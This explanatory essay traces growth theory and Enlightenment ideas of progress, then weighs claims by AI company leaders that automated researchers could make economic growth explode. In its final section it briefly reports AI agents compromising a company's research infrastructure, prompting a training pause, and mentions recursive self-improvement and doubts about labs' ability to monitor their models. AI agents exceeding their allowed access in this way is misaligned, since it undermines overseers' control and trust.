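# Can AI Overcome the Limits to Knowledge Growth, and Would Economic Growth Then Explode?

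## How economists link knowledge to growth

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as the yearly percentage change in inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the total value that producers add in a year. Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that GDP per person in the United States has grown at a fairly stable rate of about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Economists trace much of that growth to knowledge. Knowing how to make better seeds, engines and software lets the same number of people produce more.

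Many people in Silicon Valley now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will produce knowledge far faster than human researchers can, and that the world economy could then grow by 20 or 30 percent a year. Economists developed most of the theory behind this argument decades before today's AI, to explain why growth has been so steady.

### Growth rates since antiquity

For most of history the world economy barely grew. Zucman's *Income growth in the long run* reproduces the yearly averages below, which the economist Thomas Piketty compiled.

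| Period | World output | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1700 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1913 to 2012 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

World output growth exceeded 4 percent a year between 1950 and 1990, when Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States. Countries that are catching up can grow very fast because they adopt techniques that others have already developed. Zucman puts China's growth at 8 percent a year, compared with a norm of 1 to 2 percent per person in countries that already use the best techniques.

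The early figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* joins three datasets to reach back to the year 1, and rounds everything before 1990 because the underlying numbers are uncertain. The Bank of England's *How has growth changed over time?* puts growth in world output per person at 0.01 percent a year for nearly 3,000 years before 1750, while in the OECD's *The World Economy*, the historian Angus Maddison estimates that average income rose by about half between 1000 and 1820, which works out at 0.05 percent a year. Either rate was probably too slow for people to notice within a lifetime.

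*Explosive growth* means growth of world output about ten times faster than in the past century, roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, sustained for years. The exact threshold varies slightly between papers. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets it at more than 30 percent a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) requires output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound after a disaster does not count.

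Doubling times make these rates easier to grasp. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. At 10 percent it doubles in a little over 7 years, and at 30 percent in about 2.6. Over two decades, 2 percent annual growth makes an economy one and a half times as large, while 30 percent makes it 190 times as large.

All of these are cases of *exponential* growth, in which the percentage rate stays the same and every doubling takes equally long. In *hyperbolic* growth the percentage rate itself keeps rising as the economy gets bigger. If Y is output, the equation is

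change in Y per year = k·Y^c, with c greater than 1,

where k is a constant. When c equals 1 the growth is exponential. Suppose instead that c is 2 and that the first doubling takes 35 years. The next doubling takes 17.5 years and the one after it less than 9. Each interval is half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 years. Mathematicians call the end date a singularity.

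Over the long run, economic growth looks more hyperbolic than exponential. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, each time the world economy has doubled, the yearly increase in output has become about 2.8 to 3.4 times as large. Under exponential growth, it would exactly double. Davidson reports that world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. One explanation is that, until the late nineteenth century, higher output supported more people and so more inventors.

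A hyperbolic curve fitted to the data from 10,000 BCE onwards reaches infinite output by 2047. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must fail before then, and it has a poor record as a forecast. AI Impacts found that the growth rates of 1300 to 1950 pointed to infinite output in the late twentieth century. Instead, output per person in the richest countries grew at a roughly constant rate for a century. The historical data show that growth rates can rise tenfold, but they are no use for predicting when growth might explode.

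### Why more machines are not enough

A natural first guess is that countries grow by saving part of their output and building machines with it. In 1956 the economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked out how far that can go. Take a workforce that grows at a rate n and a society that saves a fixed share s of its output. If k is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) per worker, and f(k) is the output that one worker produces with it, then

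change in k = s·f(k) − n·k.

The term s·f(k) is new investment per worker, and n·k is the investment needed to equip new workers as well as existing ones. The second term rises in proportion to k, but output per worker rises by less with each addition to k, which economists call *diminishing returns*. Someone with one lathe gains a lot from a second but little from a tenth, because the amount of labor and the state of technology stay the same. Eventually n·k catches up with s·f(k), all new investment goes into equipping new workers, and output per worker stops growing.

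In a common version of the model, doubling capital per worker raises output per worker by only 26 percent. If a country doubles its saving rate from 20 to 40 percent, its output per worker eventually rises by about 41 percent. This gain is large, but output per worker stops growing again once the transition is over.

Solow also described an exception that matters a great deal for AI. If machines stay productive enough no matter how many each worker has, investment alone can raise capital and output per worker without limit. This does not happen in ordinary economies because machines still need people to run them.

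Long-run growth in output per person must therefore come from producing more with the same amount of labour and capital. Economists measure this as *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and use it as a rough gauge of applied knowledge. Because it is a residual, it also includes anything else the statisticians left out.

Jones splits the 2 percent yearly growth in US GDP per person since 1950 into 0.5 percentage points from longer schooling, 0.2 points from a larger share of people in work and 1.3 points from productivity. Capital contributes essentially nothing in this accounting because the amount of capital per unit of output has hardly changed. When better technology makes more machines worth buying, Jones counts the growth from those machines under productivity.

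### Ideas as an input that everyone can share

Solow's model took the growth of technology as given. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), for which he later received a Nobel Prize, addressed where that growth comes from. Romer treated technology as instructions for combining raw materials. A century earlier, people could make something to look at from iron oxide only by using it as a pigment. By 1990, new instructions let them coat plastic tape with the same material to record video.

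Instructions differ from most economic goods because they are *nonrival*: any number of people can use them at once without using them up. A machine is rival because two factories cannot use the same one at once. A skill in a person's head is also rival. In Romer's example, teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. A design costs a lot to create but almost nothing to copy. Jones gives the example of a spreadsheet program, whose code needs to be written only once for a million workers to use it, although each worker still needs a computer.

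As a result, doubling every input can more than double output. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds one factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output of storage, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Suppose the firm also doubles the design effort, and the 20,000 hours yield a 30-megabyte drive that the same kind of factory can produce. With twice as much of every input, the firm then makes three times as much storage.

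Economists call this *increasing returns to scale*, meaning that doubling all inputs, ideas included, more than doubles output. The tripling is just Romer's illustration, but the general result assumes only that copying a factory along with its workers doubles output and that a better design is worth something. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, so a discovery made anywhere can raise incomes everywhere.

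If competition pushed the price of each drive down to the cost of making one more, the firm would never recover the cost of the design. Romer argues that firms can recover this cost because ideas are partly *excludable*. A patent stops rivals from making the inventor's product, so the inventor can charge a higher price, which pays for the research. Rivals can still read the patent and learn from it, so every design also adds to the stock of knowledge that later inventors can use.

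### The idea production function

How much new knowledge does a given research effort yield? Growth economists answer with an equation, the *idea production function*:

growth rate of A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, measured by the productivity it makes possible. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is lower, they make less than twice the progress, because some of them get in each other's way or discover the same things.

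The exponent β measures *diminishing returns to research*, or how steeply the effort needed for each further 1 percent of progress rises as knowledge accumulates. If β is zero, each 1 percent takes as much effort as the last. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Many papers use an equivalent equation for the absolute amount of new knowledge, in which A has the exponent φ and β = 1 − φ. (Erdil and Besiroglu instead use φ for β itself.) In the absolute form, it is easier to see that when β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, but not enough to sustain the percentage growth rate. When β is above 1, earlier discoveries make even the same absolute increase in knowledge harder to achieve.

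Romer's model is the case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. A fixed number of researchers then produces steady growth for ever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose β = 0 partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking.

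Jones disagrees on the evidence. The number of researchers has risen many times over since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined, which is hard to square with β = 0. If β is positive, growth can be steady only when rising research effort exactly offsets rising difficulty. The algebra is short. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, R^λ·A^(−β) must stay constant, so λ times the growth of R must equal β times the growth of A. Hence

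steady growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / β.

If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1 (close to the value Jones gives for the US economy as a whole), knowledge grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3 percent a year. The formula includes the growth rate of research effort but not its size.

A one-off doubling of the number of researchers immediately raises growth from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, but half of the extra growth is gone within about ten years. Productivity eventually settles about 25 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed. If research effort stops growing altogether, the growth rate halves in 25 years and halves again over the next 50.

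In this theory, which economists call *semi-endogenous growth*, productivity keeps growing only while research effort keeps growing. The share of the population doing research cannot exceed 100 percent, and researchers cannot spend ever more years at school, so eventually research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since 1950, and that more than 80 percent of the growth came from changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. On this view, growth in the richest countries is likely to slow unless something other than people can do the research.

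Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that growth would also have stayed flat if adding researchers hardly helps, for instance because experiments have to be done in sequence. In the equation, λ and β would then both be close to zero. Which explanation is right matters little while all researchers are human. It becomes important if millions of artificial researchers could be added, because if research has to be sequential, growth soon reaches a limit that more researchers cannot raise.

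### When one task can stand in for another

New knowledge rarely improves every task at once, so the effect of a breakthrough depends on how well the improved task can replace the others. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

Suppose a bakery's output depends equally on baking bread and delivering it. Both tasks and output start at a level of 1. Then a new oven makes baking 100 times as productive, while delivery stays the same. The table shows the resulting output under the standard formula for combining tasks.

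| σ | Output after baking improves 100-fold | Limit if baking improves for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | about 30 | none |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | none |

At σ = 0, the bakery can sell only as much bread as its vans can carry, so the new oven is useless. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in baking nearly doubles output, but no further improvement in baking can raise output past double its original level. Whenever σ is below one, every task is essential, and the task that improves most slowly eventually limits growth. If σ is above one, progress in a single task can raise output indefinitely.

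The same measure, σ, describes how easily machines can replace workers. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than one today, which is why adding machines runs into the limit that Solow described. Machines are an *accumulable* input, meaning that people can have more of them by investing more output. Labour is not accumulable as long as parents in rich countries don't have more children when incomes rise. If AI made capital a close enough substitute for labour to push σ well above one, an economy could build more of what is now its scarce input, and Solow's exception could become the normal case.

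## The Enlightenment belief that knowledge can grow without end

The belief that knowledge can grow without end, and that its growth keeps making people richer, is much older than growth theory. Herrmann-Pillath, in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, describes it as a conviction that the West has held since the Enlightenment, the European movement of the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that emphasized reason and experiment. The belief combines two claims, neither of which implies the other. For example, a society could keep learning about distant stars forever without getting richer.

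### Bacon's programme of useful knowledge

The English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon argued for the second claim in the early seventeenth century. In a preface that *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon* quotes, he urges readers to seek knowledge "for the benefit and use of life" and not for pleasure, profit or fame. His unfinished story *New Atlantis*, published after his death in 1626, describes an island with a research college called Salomon's House. In a passage included in the Francis Bacon Research Trust's *Francis Bacon's New Atlantis* (2020), a member says the college exists to discover the causes of things and to enlarge human power, "to the effecting of all things possible".

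This is a very ambitious goal, but it does not imply that knowledge is unbounded, since the list of possible things might be finite. Bacon contributed the idea that a society could organise progress. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls this the Baconian programme. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2005) describes its followers as wanting to enlarge the stock of useful knowledge and apply natural philosophy, the name for science at the time, to technical problems.

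### Condorcet's argument for indefinite progress

The French mathematician and politician Nicolas de Condorcet went further in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which he wrote while hiding from the revolutionary government. He died in 1794, a year before it was published. In the last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he begins by saying that people could never run out of things to discover. He argues that the relations between magnitudes alone are too many for the human mind to grasp, so there will always be more left to learn than people already know.

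Condorcet argued that knowledge becomes simpler to handle as it grows, so learning what others have already found need not take all of a scholar's powers and leave none for discovery. Scientists group scattered facts under general laws, build more exact instruments and devise better notation, so the same mind can take in more. He observed that a young man leaving school in his day might know more mathematics than Newton had acquired by deep study. He also expected many more people to contribute to discovery, because even in the most enlightened countries barely one in fifty talented people received the education they needed.

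In the idea production function, simpler methods keep diminishing returns to research (β) low, and wider schooling raises research effort (R). Condorcet gives no reason to think that simpler methods could keep β at zero, but his conclusion does not require it, because he argues only that the stock of truths can always increase. The stock can grow without end even as its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, as in a library that adds one book a year.

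Condorcet gives the word *indefinite* two meanings, using the length of human life as his example. A quantity that grows indefinitely may eventually exceed any figure, as the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … does, or it may keep rising towards a ceiling that it never passes, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … rises towards 2. He admits that nobody yet knows whether human improvement has such a ceiling.

He was more confident that knowledge brings prosperity, which he called an "unavoidable consequence" of new discoveries. Better machines would cut the time and labour needed to make each product. Manufacturers would use less raw material, and a smaller plot of land would yield more food.

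Condorcet then raises an objection to his own view. If people live better, they will have more children, and population might eventually outgrow the food supply. He thinks this point is very distant, and he wonders how far chemistry might by then have advanced in turning the elements into food. Even if the food supply has a limit, he expects people to avoid disaster and stay prosperous by choosing to have fewer children, because they will see their duty as giving happiness to those who are born rather than adding to their number.

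### Malthus's reply and what became of his prediction

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus answered Condorcet in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He agreed with Condorcet about what happens when population outgrows food, but thought it had been happening throughout recorded history. He assumed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while farmers can at best add the same fixed amount of food every 25 years. After a century there would be 16 times as many people but only five times as much food. In practice, hunger and other forms of misery or vice would keep the population from growing that much. Better farming would therefore support more people without making them richer for long. Malthus took Condorcet's suggestion that people could choose to have fewer children as a hint at birth control or promiscuity, and condemned both.

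Malthus also objects to Condorcet's logic, accusing him of confusing a limit that nobody can locate with no limit at all. Breeders in Leicestershire were producing sheep with ever smaller heads and legs. Nobody could say how small these parts might become, but Malthus was sure that they would never be as small as a rat's. Similarly, no gardener could claim to have seen the largest possible carnation, but none would ever grow one as big as a cabbage.

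Malthus aimed this argument at Condorcet's hopes for a longer human life, but it applies just as well to anyone who infers from past discoveries that discovery will never end. It does not prove that knowledge has a limit. To show that, a sceptic would need to find a reason why discovery must stop, comparable to the limit on how much weight a carnation stalk can bear. Modern writers including the philosopher Nicholas Rescher and the physicist David Deutsch have taken up that question.

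Malthus's prediction about population began to fail within his lifetime. According to *Was Malthus right?* (Davenport, 2025), the first English census, in 1801, counted 8.7 million people, many more than most commentators had expected. By the time Malthus died in 1834, there were over 13 million, with no large rise in death rates. In later editions he conceded that people could limit their numbers by marrying later, which made lasting gains in living standards possible. World population has since grown from about 1 billion to 8 billion, while consumption per person has risen many times over. More than half of all people now live in places where births are too few to replace the population, and richer countries tend to have fewer children. Condorcet predicted how people would behave much more accurately than Malthus did.

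The pressure that Malthus described was real, though. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimate that before 1760 England's population could grow by up to 0.4 percent a year without lowering real wages (wages adjusted for prices). Between 1761 and 1850 it could grow by up to 1.5 percent a year, because technology was improving faster. Population growth peaked at 1.5 percent around the end of the Napoleonic Wars, so technology only just kept up.

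When Crafts and Mills rerun those years with the old limit of 0.4 percent, real wages fall to 12 percent of their 1780 level by 1840. They do not consider this realistic, since births would have fallen long before wages sank that far. Their model also leaves out any effect of a larger population on invention. But the result shows how much wages depended on the limit rising, and why someone writing in 1798 might have expected them to collapse.

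Malthus seems to have been less right about the centuries before him. Crafts and Mills find that workers' real annual earnings in England rose by about 0.45 percent a year from 1660, while the population grew from 5.3 million to 7.2 million by 1780. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* also reports that statistical evidence from pre-industrial Europe gives little support to the idea of a trap in which population growth always pulls wages back down.

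### The economists who expected growth to stop

In *An interview with Joel Mokyr, author of A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr puts the turning point at around 1700. By then, he says, European intellectuals broadly agreed that material progress was desirable and possible, and that useful knowledge was the way to achieve it. This belief is weaker than the one Herrmann-Pillath describes, because it doesn't imply that growth can continue for ever. The leading economists of the next 150 years expected growth to end in what they called the *stationary state*, in which capital and population stop increasing.

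Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), thought that each country could acquire only as much wealth as its soil, climate and location allowed. Once a country reached that limit, competition would push wages and profits very low. He believed China had probably stopped growing long before, with less wealth than it could have acquired under better laws.

David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) explains how growth could end. Suppose a worker on the best land grows 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 60 to live on, which leaves the farmer who employs him a profit of 40. As the population grows, farmers have to cultivate worse land, where a worker grows only 70 sacks and the profit is 10. Profit on the best land also falls to 10, because farmers compete for that land until its owner can charge the other 30 sacks as rent. Once farmers reach land that yields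 only 60 sacks, profit is zero and nobody has a reason to invest. Better tools and farming methods raise yields and delay this outcome, but Ricardo did not expect them to do so indefinitely. His argument is similar to Solow's, except that the input people cannot multiply is land instead of labour.

John Stuart Mill distinguished the two claims most clearly. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that human power over nature was growing with no foreseeable limit and that scientific knowledge showed no sign of nearing its boundaries. But he thought wealth must eventually stop growing. Unlike Smith, he rather looked forward to this. He believed people could keep improving their minds and their society, and that better machines would shorten their working hours instead of producing more goods.

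Calling endless economic growth the Enlightenment view is therefore misleading, because Condorcet defended a version of it but the economists who studied growth most closely rejected it. The stationary state has not arrived so far, partly because industrial economies came to depend less on land. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes much of the faster growth in English output during the Industrial Revolution to this shift rather than to faster productivity growth. Ricardo's argument could still apply to some other input that people cannot increase. Mokyr's *Long Term Growth and Technological Change* lists, among the big questions of economic history, whether sustained growth is the normal state of an economy or the past 200 years are an exception.

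### How useful knowledge became self-sustaining

Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for his explanation of why growth began and then continued. Europeans had made important inventions for centuries, including the heavy plough, the windmill and the printing press. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) shows that incomes in Britain and Sweden still barely grew between the early fourteenth century and the early eighteenth. In Mokyr's view, inventors usually knew that a technique worked but not why, so they had little idea how to improve it or what else to try. Some wasted years on perpetual motion machines because they didn't know enough physics to see that such machines were impossible.

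Mokyr calls knowing why *propositional knowledge*, which covers facts and regularities about nature, and knowing how *prescriptive knowledge*, such as a recipe or a design. From the seventeenth century onwards, each increasingly helped the other to grow. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) gives the steam engine as an example. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump, and the new understanding of pressure and vacuums led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707.

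Technology also helped science. In the nineteenth century the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands, but he could not explain why, which may have delayed acceptance of his finding. Biologists needed good microscopes to identify the bacteria responsible, and those microscopes depended on a lens that Joseph Jackson Lister had designed in 1830 to remove blur and false colours.

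Mokyr describes this as a feedback loop that "possibly diverges", meaning it might keep speeding up indefinitely. Growth in the richest countries has been steady, so the loop seems to have sustained growth without accelerating it.

For the loop to work, people who knew why things worked and people who knew how to make them had to learn from each other. Mokyr calls the effort to make this easier the *Industrial Enlightenment*. *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity* describes how people involved in it surveyed and catalogued craftsmen's methods so that others could copy the best ones. Mokyr compares the resulting works, which ranged from Denis Diderot's *Encyclopédie* to practical handbooks, with search engines. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, also points to the learned societies and coffeehouses where scholars met engineers. He cites research showing that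 English counties with more libraries, scientific societies and mechanics' institutes produced more inventions, though inventive places may also have founded more libraries.

Inventors also needed a society that would let them put their ideas to use. New machines ruined some established trades, and workers rioted and smashed the machines. Mokyr argues that Britain was unusual because its government sided firmly with the innovators, while rulers elsewhere were more willing to compromise.

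### Objections to Mokyr's account

Historians long held that science had little to do with the early Industrial Revolution. One said that the new textile machines contained nothing that would have puzzled Archimedes, and engineers had been building heat engines for decades before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory. Mokyr largely accepts this, but replies that useful knowledge includes far more than science. His exemplar is John Smeaton, an engineer who had learned to measure and experiment. Smeaton tested scale models of waterwheels to find out which design performed best, whether or not he could explain why. The reply is reasonable, but it makes Mokyr's account harder to test, because almost any skilled improvement now counts as useful knowledge.

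The economic historian Robert Allen offers a different explanation. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers and burned fuel paid for themselves in Britain well before they did elsewhere. Mokyr objects that industry often started in counties where wages were fairly low but skilled mechanics were plentiful. Nuvolari thinks both may be right, since a country needs people who can build machines and a reason to buy them. Others stress the demand for British goods from overseas trade and empire. Nuvolari says Mokyr does not treat this demand as an important cause.

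The Enlightenment reached from Scotland to Russia, so it cannot by itself explain why Britain industrialised first. Mokyr answers that the British version was more practical and that Britain had more craftsmen who could turn a design into a working product. He attributes the Enlightenment itself to Bacon and Newton, and to Europe's division into many states, which let a thinker persecuted by one ruler move to another country and keep publishing.

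English productivity growth also began too early for *New Atlantis* or the Industrial Enlightenment to have started it. In the 2025 version of their study, Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity did not grow at all before 1600 and then began to rise by 2 percent a decade. *New Atlantis* appeared a quarter of a century later, and the Industrial Enlightenment came long after 1600. But 2 percent a decade is very slow, and the rate rose to 5 percent only after 1810, when the societies and handbooks had been spreading knowledge for generations. This later acceleration fits Mokyr's main aim, which is to explain why growth continued after about 1820 instead of dying out like every earlier burst of invention.

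## The argument that AI removes the limit

Several leaders of AI companies think that a shortage of people able to do research has held back Mokyr's feedback loop between science and technology, and that AI will end this shortage. Their argument has six premises, which concern economics, AI or nature:

1. Lasting growth comes from new knowledge (economics).
2. There is far more to discover than people have found so far (nature).
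3. A shortage of capable researchers is what slows discovery (economics).
4. AI can supply researchers in any number (AI).
5. Faster discovery becomes faster growth in output (economics).
6. Physical limits, such as those on energy and materials, do not bind soon (nature).

The conclusion depends on all six. If discovery is slow because experiments take time, for example, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for results. In terms of the idea production function, the argument is that AI can raise research effort (R) enormously and that the extra effort won't be wasted on duplication (λ is not close to zero). Whether growth would then explode also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

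### Knowledge as the source of growth

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls scientific progress "the biggest driver of overall progress" in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Most growth economists would broadly agree, at least about the richest countries, so this is the least controversial premise.

Altman also expects many discoveries, and imagines that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, is more cautious about physics. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he points out that particle physicists already have many theories but too little data to choose between them. He thinks greater intelligence would not help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He is much more hopeful about biology, where he believes scientists who were better at connecting what is already known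 could make hundreds of major discoveries.

In summer 2025 The Economist's *What if AI made the world’s economic growth explode?*, by Henry Curr, put the question to general readers. It raises the possibility that even a superintelligence would run out of ideas. It quotes a 2017 paper in which the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues wrote that AI might solve a problem with the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

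The argument requires enough undiscovered knowledge for a few decades of explosive growth. That is a lot, but the argument does not require Condorcet's belief that discovery can continue forever.

### Why researchers might be the scarce input

Amodei, a former biologist, bases his case for the third premise on biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

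He gives several reasons. A tiny number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts. And because many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could work on them simultaneously.

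This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Scientists who have made one big discovery tend to get better laboratories and more funding, which may explain part of their later success. CRISPR's potential is obvious now, but in 1990 CRISPR was one of thousands of bacterial oddities. Amodei also mentions discoveries delayed because other scientists did not support promising work. Extra researchers would not necessarily fix that, since someone would still have to decide which of them to support.

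Nor does Amodei think that intelligence is all that research needs. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he lists five factors that could similarly limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and scientists must often run experiments one after another.
- Some questions cannot be answered without data that nobody has.
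- Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws are absolute. Erasing a bit of information, for example, takes a certain minimum of energy.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for instance by learning from cell cultures what scientists now learn from live animals.

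He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and is even open to 1,000 years in that time. But because of the limits, he is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one. Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of tests and each takes a year. A million researchers could test far more treatments at once, but none would be ready in less than five years.

### Researchers by the million

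Amodei calls the AI he has in mind a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and could direct laboratory equipment or human assistants through a computer. The hardware used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks readers to imagine 50 million of these geniuses.

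AI could change the supply of researchers this much because companies can copy a trained model for almost nothing. In Romer's terms, the model is nonrival, while a scientist's skill is rival. AI would make research effort an input that can be accumulated, but companies would still have to pay for the chips and electricity that each running copy needs, so "in any number" means as many as the hardware can run.

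Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) describes a much less capable worker, a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do on tasks of up to a couple of days. It needs a lot of supervision and does not have the biggest new ideas. Altman then asks readers to imagine a million such agents, and the same in every other field of knowledge work. These agents could be very valuable. But if a few exceptionally skilled people make most of the important discoveries, as Amodei's evidence from biology suggests, a million junior colleagues may not add many more.

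Supporters expect AI to improve beyond that level partly by doing AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines *recursive self-improvement* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Altman writes that progress would be very different if AI let researchers do ten years of work in a year or a month.

Before its stock market listing, Anthropic described one way this could work in a video for investors, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. The company looks for "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train an equally intelligent model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier reduces the computing power needed from 100 units to 25, and a second fourfold multiplier reduces it to about 6. Anthropic expects its model Claude to discover multipliers "entirely by itself", and to find them faster and faster. The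 company had a reason to be optimistic, because it was trying to sell shares.

In 2024 Amodei thought this loop would probably happen but would matter less than people might imagine. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but its effect on the rest of science would be subject to the same limits as that of any other intelligence.

### When the companies expect automated researchers

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, announced that the company had met its intern-level goal by its own measurements. It defines an "intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher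 a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI has kept the date for its second goal, but what it means by the goal is less clear. Fortune (2026) describes the planned system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Altman and Pachocki wrote only that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its human researchers (*Built for broad benefit*, June 2026). OpenAI could achieve that even if people still chose every research question.

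Anthropic is less definite about timing. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, within one or two years, one generation of AI might autonomously build the next. *When AI builds itself*, published later that year, dates this stage "20XX?" in its timeline. Anthropic found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was much worse than people at choosing goals.

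One objection is that choosing goals matters most. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. Even if Claude never learns to choose good questions, each researcher could direct far more work. This is a good argument that AI research will speed up. But if people must still choose the questions, they remain a scarce input, and progress no longer depends only on how many researchers AI can supply.

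Both companies also name other bottlenecks. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which makes those tasks weak links. It also says that a shortage of computing power holds research back and may become more important as other obstacles shrink. In *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, also points to "data and compute bottlenecks".

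The companies might also choose to slow down. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. But he believes no laboratory is good enough at aligning and monitoring its models to keep scaling them at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its AI agents compromised its research infrastructure.

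### From discoveries to output

In 2024 Amodei was more confident that AI could invent fundamental technologies than that it could raise economic growth, because people and institutions constrain an economy in many ways. By 2026 he called much faster growth "almost guaranteed" and wrote that 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible.

Amodei says he had suggested this range in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but that essay offered 20 percent growth as a "dream scenario" for developing countries only. Half of that growth would come from AI helping governments make better economic decisions, and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped to develop. His precedent for the first half is the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. Those economies were catching up, though, so their record is little evidence of how fast the richest countries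 could grow.

A tenfold acceleration would still produce growth of roughly 10 to 20 percent a year. In Jones's accounting, productivity adds about 1.3 percent a year to US output per person. If ten years of those gains arrived every year, output per person would grow by about 14 percent a year, which is extraordinary but short of explosive growth. If ten years of gains arrived every month, output per person would almost quintuple in a year. These calculations assume that every part of the economy speeds up equally, but Amodei's tenfold estimate is for biology and Altman is writing about AI research.

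The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that the rest of the economy would keep up. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he argues that human imperfections, institutions and laws constrain progress more than Amodei allows. Amodei takes the objection seriously, but thinks a large group of very smart researchers could speed up progress on many social problems as well as scientific ones.

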